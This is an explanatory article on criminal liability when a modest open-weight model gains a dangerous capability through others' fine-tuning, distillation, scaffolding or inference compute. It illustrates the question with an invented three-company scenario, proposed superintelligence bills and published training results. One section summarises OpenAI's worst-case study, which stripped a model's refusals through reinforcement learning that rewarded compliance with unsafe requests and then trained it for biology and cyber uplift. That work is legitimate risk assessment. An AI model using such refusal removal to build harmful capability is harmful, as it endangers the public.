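# Who commits the crime when a modest AI model becomes dangerous through fine-tuning, scaffolding or inference-time compute

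## The offence, the three actors and a worked scenario

A capability-defined offence is a crime defined by what an artificial intelligence (AI) model or system can do. Ordinary criminal law already punishes people who use AI to commit fraud or break into computers. A capability-defined offence applies earlier, to whoever builds, holds or runs the dangerous system, even if nobody has used it to hurt anyone. Britain has enacted something close to this for certain image generators, and legislators in Washington and London have introduced bills that would do the same for "superintelligence", roughly an AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work.

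Such a law assumes that somebody built the dangerous system, but a model can become more capable after its developer has finished with it. One company might train a fairly ordinary model and publish it, a second might fine-tune it slightly, and a third might connect it to tools and run it with far more inference-time compute than the first company used. If the result can do something the law forbids and the original model could not, each company can reasonably argue that one of the others committed the crime.

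### How a model gets its abilities

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and produces text, governed by numbers called weights. A large model has many billions of them. The weights start out random. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token (a piece of text, about a word or less) with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Over trillions of tokens, this produces a model that can write essays, translate and program. Developers don't put these abilities in by hand, and they mostly learn what the abilities are by testing. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to American criminal law for lawyers whose cases involve generative AI, describes the behaviour of such models as "largely unexplainable and, consequently, unpredictable", which is a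 problem for a statute that requires people to predict it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. The fine-tuner might show it several thousand worked examples of the behaviour he wants, or use reinforcement learning, which lets the model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights to favour whatever succeeded. Both methods change the weights and produce a new model. The fine-tuner needs access to the weights, or the cooperation of a company that holds them. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, often without the knowledge of the company that trained them.

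Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with, without changing its weights. It lets a model that could otherwise only reply search the web, run the program it has just written, read the error message, keep notes and try again.

Inference means running a trained model. Every token the model writes takes computation, and a user with money can buy more of it. The model may then reason at length before it answers, or attempt the same problem a hundred times while another program picks the best attempt. Computation used this way is usually called inference-time compute, and it also leaves the weights unchanged.

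The base model is the model as it stood before the enhancement in question, including any earlier training. The assembled system is the base model together with its fine-tuning, scaffolding and inference budget. A law could apply its prohibition to either one.

### Two ways to define a forbidden model

A compute-defined offence depends on how much computation went into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The totals are so large that drafters write them as powers of ten (10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros).

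Lawmakers like this kind of definition because a developer can work out the figure before training starts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, says that limits on capability would be ideal. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* settles on computation because nobody can know what a model is capable of until after training, when it may be too late to contain it. Outsiders can also check a training run by monitoring the chips, and people are less likely to cross a compute limit by accident than a capability limit. That last point should matter to criminal lawyers, who generally think that people should be able to tell in advance whether they are about to commit a crime.

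A capability definition is appealing because it targets the danger lawmakers fear, and it still applies when better methods produce that danger with less computation. But capabilities are hard to measure. Nobody can determine a capability by inspecting a model's weights, so an evaluator has to choose the tasks, write the instructions, decide which tools the model may use and how long it may work, and then count the successes. Changing any of those choices may change the score. A finding that a model "has" a capability is therefore a finding about that model in a particular set-up, and if a statute does not specify the set-up, a court will have to.

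### The law so far

The British offence is in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. This is only partly a capability definition, because it also depends on what the thing is for. The Act creates a second offence, which covers both making and adapting what the government's overview of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* calls "nudification tools". The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect in June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In the summer, the official text still marked the section on child abuse image generators as prospective, meaning that it was not yet in force.

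Everything else is a proposal. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill uses both kinds of definition. It would permanently ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains and temporarily pause systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the same month, but the government has said it does not support it (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

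Private groups have also drafted model treaties that they hope governments will adopt. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft describes a ban on superintelligence backed by a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Such a treaty binds states, so each state would presumably need its own criminal statute before it could imprison anyone.

There is no settled case law on any of these texts, so arguments about how a court would read them have to start from general criminal law.

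### What a prosecutor has to prove

A crime has several elements, and the prosecution normally has to prove every one. One element is the act, which is the conduct the statute forbids. The statute's choice of verb matters a great deal with AI, because a law against training a model does not cover someone who only runs it. Sobel's bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems, which is broad enough to cover people involved at different stages.

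The mental element is the state of mind that the crime requires. A defendant acts purposely if he wants the outcome, knowingly if he is aware of the relevant facts, recklessly if he sees a serious risk and takes it anyway, and negligently if he misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Most ordinary American criminal statutes require knowledge, according to Just Security, though a defendant who deliberately avoids learning the facts may count as knowing them. Even recklessness can be hard to prove against a manufacturer. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and chose to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

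Many crimes also require a circumstance or a result. A circumstance is a fact that must be true when the defendant acts. For example, a shopkeeper who sells beer to a child is guilty because of the customer's age at the time of the sale. A result is something the conduct causes, and it can happen later. If the defendant gives the poison on Monday and the victim dies on Friday, it is still murder.

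Causation is the link between the conduct and the result. Courts usually ask whether the result would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and then whether the connection is close enough for blame to be fair. Someone else's free and deliberate intervening act can break that link. Prosecutors seem reluctant to look beyond the person closest to the harm. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

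Complicity is liability for helping or encouraging another person's crime. It generally requires that the other person actually committed the crime. In American law the helper must also act with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, and Just Security stresses that knowing about it is not enough. The guide contrasts two companies. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to help them escape detection, and juries convicted several of its officers under a statute with a similar intent requirement. FedEx faced drug charges for shipping the goods of online pharmacies that it allegedly knew were illegal, but it had given them the same service as its other customers, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial.

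### When must the capability exist?

Suppose a statute prohibits anyone from training a model that has capability X. It does not specify when the model must have X, and the elements above permit two different answers.

The capability might be a circumstance, like the customer's age. The model must then have X when training ends, and nothing strangers do to it later can make a lawful training run a crime. This is probably the more natural reading of the present tense in "has", but it makes the law easy to evade, since a developer could stop just short of X and leave someone else to add the rest.

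Or the capability might be a result, like the death on Friday. Training could then become criminal long afterwards, once somebody's improvements produce X, if the prosecution can prove causation and the required state of mind. This raises a problem of fairness, because the trainer's state of mind has to be judged as of the training, when X did not exist and perhaps nobody had thought of the method that would later produce it.

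Some drafters have tried to close the gap with broader definitions. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" a list of characteristics. (The bill relies on fines of at least $1,000,000 a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.) *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of Sanders and Casar's proposal, used the same wording. Under this definition, what matters is how close the model already was to having those characteristics when it was trained. But "easily" could refer to money, time or skill, and a change that is easy for an expert may be beyond most people. "Modified" is also unclear. Fine-tuning plainly modifies a model, but a scaffold changes nothing inside it, so a defendant could say that the model was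 never modified and that the new capability belongs to the software around it. The 2025 bill does not obviously resolve this, because it defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", which could describe the model, the scaffold or the two together.

### Company A, B and C

The following scenario is invented, and so is its statute, which forbids some capability X and prescribes a test for it.

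Company A trains a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) on 2 trillion tokens of text and releases the weights for anyone to download. B downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 5 billion more tokens. C puts B's version in an agent scaffold, which lets the model plan and carry out a task over many steps by itself, and allows it to reason for a million tokens on each task. C's system passes the test for X.

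Only that complete system succeeds. A's model and B's version both fail when evaluators test them alone. A's original model fails even inside C's scaffold with the full million tokens, so B's fine-tuning was also necessary.

| Actor | Role | Contribution | Effect on the weights | Does the product pass alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original trainer | Trains and releases the base model | Creates them | No |
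| B | Modifier | Fine-tunes the model | Changes them | No |
| C | Deployer | Chooses the scaffold and pays for the inference | None | Yes, but only with A's and B's work inside it |

The roles describe what a person did, and one company can fill all three. If a developer keeps its weights private, fine-tunes its own model and sells access to the finished agent, there is little question about who committed the crime. The question is harder when different parties fill the roles, as happens with open-weight models. The facts leave open what A, B and C each knew or intended. A may have tested its model carefully and found nothing dangerous, or may have known what a competent fine-tuner could do with it.

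Under the statute against training a model that has X, nobody is guilty if the capability must exist when training ends. A and B each trained a model without X, and C, who runs the only system with X, trained nothing. If the capability may arrive later, A and B could become criminals on the day C switches the system on, possibly years after either of them last touched the model. C would still have trained nothing, so the statute would need another verb, such as "deploy" or "possess", to cover C. The Sanders and Casar bill has both, along with "develop" and "fund", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile commentary on the bill.

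## Fine-tuning and distillation: capability added by changing the weights

In the scenario, Company A trained its model on 2 trillion tokens, and Company B then trained it on 5 billion more. Each token takes about the same amount of computation in either kind of training, so B did roughly one four-hundredth as much computation as A. Whether so little extra training can give a model an ability it lacked depends on B's method and on the model B started with.

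Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training covers everything after that, including every kind of fine-tuning. The original trainer normally does some post-training before release.

### How each method changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning works like pre-training, but on a much smaller set of texts that the modifier has picked. Each text pairs a request with the answer the modifier wants. For each token of the answer, the computer works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would make that token more probable, then moves the weight a little in that direction. After a few passes through the examples, the model tends to give the same kind of answer to requests that weren't in the examples.

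The modifier needs good examples, the weights, and enough chips to hold the model while it trains. He doesn't need trillions of tokens, because the weights already encode grammar, many facts and a working knowledge of programming, so he only has to train the model on what it lacks.

Someone who doesn't have a model's weights can sometimes modify it through a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads examples, the company that owns the model trains a private copy on its own machines, and the customer uses that copy without receiving the weights. This makes it less obvious who modified the model, since the customer chose the data and the company ran the training.

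Memory is often the obstacle to fine-tuning. During training, the computer has to store several extra numbers for every weight it may change, so a model of 70 billion parameters needs a lot of expensive chips. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning reduces the memory needed by training very few numbers. In the most common version, low-rank adaptation, the modifier freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that the computer adds to them. Suppose one block of the model is a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or about 67 million. The modifier writes the correction as the product of two thin tables, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192. Their product is the same size as the original table, but the two thin tables hold only about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The modifier still needs examples and access to the weights, but can manage with far fewer chips.

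The correction is a separate file, so B could publish it without passing on A's model. Neither file would have capability X until somebody loaded the two together, which makes this an odd case for a criminal statute.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need model answers. The modifier supplies problems and an automatic way to mark the results, such as an answer key for mathematics or a set of tests for software. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which a Chinese company explained how it built a reasoning model of that name, gives the steps. The training program picks 32 problems and has the model attempt each one 16 times. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (there are also marks for layout). The program then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

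advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, then moves on to new problems. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps.

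If all 16 attempts fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a newer family of models, describes a filter that discards groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. So this kind of training can only start from problems that the model already sometimes solves, which matters when people argue about who supplied the ability.

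The modifier needs the weights, a reliable checker and many chips. The chips are needed because the model has to write out every attempt in full, though it still uses far less compute than pre-training because it processes far fewer tokens. The dataset can be small. DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics problems and 17,000 programming problems, plus some in science and logic.

The simplest form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers. The modifier sends a large number of requests to a stronger model (the teacher), keeps the good replies, and trains his own model (the student) to reproduce them. He needs the student's weights but only ordinary paid access to the teacher, although the teacher's owner may forbid the practice. Distillation is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid for the trial and error.

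Distillation can add a fourth company to the scenario, which may not know it is involved. It can also happen by accident. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages it used for pre-training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that its base model may have learned from them indirectly.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is old by now, but the company published both the cost of the added training and the scores before and after it, which few developers do. DeepSeek pre-trained a 671-billion-parameter model, V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens, then made two finished models from it. V3 answers directly, as most chatbots did at the time, while R1 writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Because both models started from the same base, the difference between them comes from post-training.

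DeepSeek first ran reinforcement learning directly on V3-Base, without any worked examples, and named the result R1-Zero. This took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. The model's success rate on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples before running reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct worked solutions and added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. It then fine-tuned on all 800,000 or so and finished with more reinforcement learning.

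DeepSeek says the whole effort took 147,000 chip-hours, including 101,000 for R1-Zero. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it cost $294,000. V3 had taken 2,788,000 hours on the same kind of chip, or $5,576,000, according to notes by the programmer Simon Willison. The added stages therefore used about 5% as many chip-hours as V3, the model they built on.

The share of actual arithmetic was probably lower still, because chips sit idle for much of a reinforcement learning run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, assumes that developers get 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% in pre-training. However, the $294,000 leaves out salaries and the trial runs that DeepSeek did on a smaller model with different chips. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that it also excludes the roughly $6 million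 spent on the base model. A modifier who downloads a base model for free doesn't have to pay for that training.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, %) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems, %) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
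| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software, %) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, %) | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |

The large gains are in mathematics and contest programming, where DeepSeek had automatic checkers and used them heavily. General knowledge barely changed. Software repair also barely changed at first, which DeepSeek attributed to having done little reinforcement learning on it. The gains held up on the 2025 edition of AIME, which appeared after training. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of its 15 problems, and V3 solved 3.3.

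Some of this improvement depends on computation at run time. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of problems from 2024 competitions, and it would presumably lose much of its advantage if limited to a few hundred. Fine-tuning trained the model to reason at length, but whoever runs it has to pay for the tokens.

### Small models trained on R1's answers

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on the same 800,000 examples. It did no reinforcement learning on them. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, so each of DeepSeek's two or three passes covered about 4.3 billion tokens, close to what B uses in the scenario.

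The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, while GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model from OpenAI, scored 9.3%. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, not far below R1. But the gains were narrow, and on graduate-level science the smallest student scored 33.8% to GPT-4o's 49.9%.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without using R1's outputs. That version scored 47.0% on AIME. Distilling from a strong teacher model cost less and produced better results, so someone modifying a model on a small budget would probably choose distillation if a suitable teacher existed.

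### What post-training adds in 2026

Developers now spend much more on this stage. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model of about a trillion parameters. That is roughly nine times what DeepSeek spent on R1 in total. The training raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, from 58.4 to 72.6. Xiaomi spent $0.9 million on reinforcement learning for Flash, a smaller model in the same family, and its score rose from 48.7 to 65.7. Both models had already received extra training on agent tasks and a short round of supervised fine-tuning, so these gains come from reinforcement learning alone.

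Xiaomi also repeated DeepSeek's distillation exercise, this time with scores for the student model before and after. The company fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, on 77.4 billion tokens of data that MiMo had generated, then applied reinforcement learning separately in each subject.

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | After distillation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
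| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repair) | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| MiMo Cyber Bench, mini (reproducing software vulnerabilities) | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |

Distillation barely changed the score on the first test, where the base model was already good, but multiplied the scores on the last two. A legislator would worry most about the cybersecurity result, since a model of this size can run on a single good graphics card. That result probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat, because Xiaomi wrote the test itself and drew it from the same kinds of task it used in training.

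No single figure describes how much of a model's total computation post-training now takes. Xiaomi gives no percentage, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The Pro run trained on 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step, or about 100 billion over the 30 steps Xiaomi charts. Pre-training used 30 trillion, so the ratio is about a third of 1%. This understates the real share of computation, because writing and grading the attempts took more than half of the reinforcement learning budget and long texts take more computation per token.

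At the other extreme, Digital Applied's marketing blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the American software company Cursor used more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training its base model. This account is second-hand and deserves some caution, but it fits a wider trend. Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis believe that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training produced 18 months of improvements.

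*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses experiments on small models to estimate the best way to divide a fixed training budget. It finds that the share for reinforcement learning should rise from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to about 28% for one of 680 million. The trend may not hold for a model a thousand times larger, but it suggests that the 5% in DeepSeek's case reflected an early attempt and not a natural limit.

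Further training can also be large in absolute terms. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual learning (continuing to train a model over time), reports a training total of 4.60 × 10^23 FLOP for its larger model, nearly half the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

All of these developers were trying to build a better product, but a criminal statute also has to deal with people who want to make a model more harmful. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could train into the larger of the two. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of more than a million dollars,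 but who could not build such a model from scratch.

They first removed the model's refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. They then trained one version to do well at biology with the help of a web browser, and another to solve cybersecurity exercises. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They also compared the biology version with three open-weight models from Chinese developers.

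In biology, the training raised scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and learned to browse. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's tests, and about level with it on tests by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group. On SecureBio's tests, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with browsing. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this task.

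In cybersecurity, the training hardly helped. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, which require a long chain of steps, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues traced most failures to poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too soon, which are general weaknesses that narrow training didn't fix. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field.

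This is probably the most serious public attempt by a developer to test what modifiers could do with its model, and it bears directly on what an original trainer can know in advance. It has limits, several of which the researchers list. Their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, so a determined attacker might have done better. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which understates what those models could do and makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Most of the tests measured harmless stand-ins for the dangerous skill. OpenAI was also assessing its own product shortly before releasing it.

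The finding is also specific to one model at one time. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so an attacker had less left to gain. DeepSeek's V3-Base had received none, and its mathematics score multiplied once DeepSeek applied it. The cybersecurity result looks especially dated now that Xiaomi has raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on vulnerability tasks from 5.7 to 47.0. The two companies used different tests, so the numbers aren't comparable, but it would be unwise to conclude from the OpenAI study that fine-tuning does little for hacking skills.

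### Whether the ability was there already

On one set of long biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the human expert baseline. If B had done this to A's model, B's lawyer would argue that the model already had much of the knowledge and that B mainly removed its refusals. Some researchers similarly claim that reinforcement learning in general mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training.

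Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. With a single attempt, models that had undergone reinforcement learning beat their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on all the mathematics tests. On one of these tests, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that after reinforcement learning a model needs fewer attempts to find solutions it could already reach, and that the training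 may even narrow the range of problems it can solve.

If this is right, whether a base model "has" capability X can depend on how many attempts the legal test allows. Suppose A's model succeeds on 1% of attempts. It will almost certainly fail on a single try, but over 256 independent tries the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%.

I would not push the argument too far on A's side or B's.

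The argument is weaker when nobody can identify the one good attempt among 256. Identifying it is easy with an answer key or software tests, but may be impossible when the task is to plan an experiment and nobody knows the answer yet. In that case, whoever turns a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries into one that succeeds reliably has added real capability.

Cursor, a real-life Company B, provides direct evidence on the other side. It took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained it further on code, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic programming jobs. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows both the average score and the best-of-several score rising during reinforcement learning, which shouldn't happen if the training only reshuffles solutions the model could already find. However,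 the report compares earlier and later points in Cursor's own run, so it doesn't show that the finished model solves problems the original Kimi never could.

The two findings may be compatible. Yue and colleagues mostly studied short tasks with a single right answer, on models of up to 32 billion parameters. They suggested that longer training and many-step interaction with an environment, both of which Cursor used, might do more.

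Researchers seem to agree that the base model matters a great deal. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. As the small models' answers grew longer, their output became repetitive. Models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters did improve. DeepSeek's explanation for R1 is that V3-Base had been trained on so much mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, that it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

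Model size alone doesn't determine how much reinforcement learning helps. DeepSeek later applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, and the result scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Cursor gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter model different amounts of extra training on code, then put each through an identical round of reinforcement learning. The better a copy predicted code before that round, the more it achieved in it. The gain probably depends on how often the base model already succeeds at the task, and parameter count is only a rough guide to that.

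Distillation is harder to describe as bringing out abilities the base model already had. Yue and colleagues found that distilled models often solve problems that their base models cannot solve even with many attempts. So B can plausibly say that the ability was largely A's work if B ran reinforcement learning on a strong base, but A has the better argument if B distilled the model from a teacher, because the ability then came from a model that A may never have used.

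## Scaffolding and inference-time compute: capability added without training

Company C does no training, but its system passes the test for X, which B's model fails on its own. Real models have improved this much from software and computing time alone, although the gain depends heavily on the task and the underlying model.

### How a scaffold works

A language model can only write text, so the scaffold has to carry out the commands it writes. Most scaffolds run a loop:

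1. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line.
2. The model writes a short plan, then a request to use one of the tools, in a fixed format.
3. The scaffold detects the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model will read next.
4. The model reads the result and writes another request. After an error message, this is usually a second try with the mistake corrected.
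5. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance of tokens, steps or time.

Many researchers call a scaffold a harness. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) say its jobs include memory, recovery from errors and the allocation of inference. Memory is a problem because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task produces more than that. The simplest scaffolds delete the oldest messages. Better ones have the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary, which programmers call compaction, or let it keep notes in files that it can reopen.

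A scaffold can also run several copies of the model on the same task and keep the best result. A program might choose the best result by running tests, or another copy of the model might compare the attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *More compute, more capability* that one long attempt leaves room to explore and recover from mistakes, while several shorter ones make it more likely that at least one succeeds.

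Teams of agents divide up the work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for solving visual puzzles in which several agents each write and test a program in a separate workspace. A refiner agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The agents in such a team can all run on the same weights with different instructions. A single task may then involve hundreds of calls to the model, according to *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi).

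### The same model in different scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with ordinary people playing the game for the first time. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, originally ran every company's models in the same plain scaffold.

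OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's poor initial score to the scaffold's handling of memory. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as many tokens.

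ARC Prize then tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both its standard scaffold and one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost at each level of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
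| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The model needed a lot of reasoning to do moderately well in the standard scaffold. In the adapted scaffold, it scored 98% at the low reasoning setting, so more reasoning could barely improve the score. The adapted scaffold also cost less at every setting. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2, which followed in November.

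The adapted scaffold arguably added nothing. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so the standard scaffold may have taken away something they normally rely on.

The objection is weaker against Schema, a scaffold with its own method. Schema makes the model write the rules of each game as a working program, check the program's predictions against the moves so far, and use the program to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had reached 38.3% with OpenAI's memory settings. They didn't change the model's weights. The figure is somewhat inflated, because they took every game that scored below 80, reran it with more reasoning, and kept the better score. The games were also public, so the designers could practise on them. But neither advantage seems likely to explain a 57-point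 gap.

More elaborate scaffolds aren't always better. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its mid-year prize for open-source entries to Tufa Labs, whose 27-billion-parameter model played the games by writing and running short programs. The team found that hand-built tools made the model worse, and credited its gains to better base models and to showing the model images of the board. Lehmann and Vahdati asked leading models to write their own scaffolds and revise them twice. Across 27 such attempts, the results ranged from zero to nearly perfect, and improvements on the practice games tended to shrink on new ones. A modest model therefore won't necessarily gain much from whatever scaffold its user has, though the user may no longer need to write it himself.

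### Long reasoning and repeated attempts

A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, however hard the question is, so an immediate answer uses very little computation. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it can use each intermediate result in the next step, and can start again if it detects a contradiction. Whoever runs the model usually decides how many tokens it may use.

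He can also ask the same question many times. Models normally choose their tokens partly at random, so each attempt may come out differently. The calculation for A's model and its 256 tries was one case of a general formula. If each of k independent attempts has a chance p of success, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. If its chance on each attempt is zero, more attempts don't help.

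The formula needs the chance of success on the particular task, but published scores are averages over many tasks. A model with an average score of 2% might have a 2% chance on every task. Or it might always solve 2 tasks in 100 and never solve the other 98, in which case it would still solve only 2 after 200 attempts at each.

Somebody also has to find the right answer among the 200. Picking one at random brings the success rate back to 2%. Picking the most common answer works only if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one, which is unlikely at 2%.

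Even a fairly good checker may not be good enough. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, and the scaffold stops at the first answer it accepts. Of 1,000 attempts, about 20 will be right and 980 wrong, and the checker will accept all 20 right answers and about 49 wrong ones. Only 29% of the accepted answers are right, and more attempts won't improve that percentage.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a perfect checker improves a model's results. They let models submit up to 999 answers to each task. One version of the experiment told the model after each submission whether it was right, and the other told it only that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with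 the feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the 9.3 overstates the gain for a user with no answer key, because the researchers gave credit if any of the submissions was right, while the user would have had to choose one.

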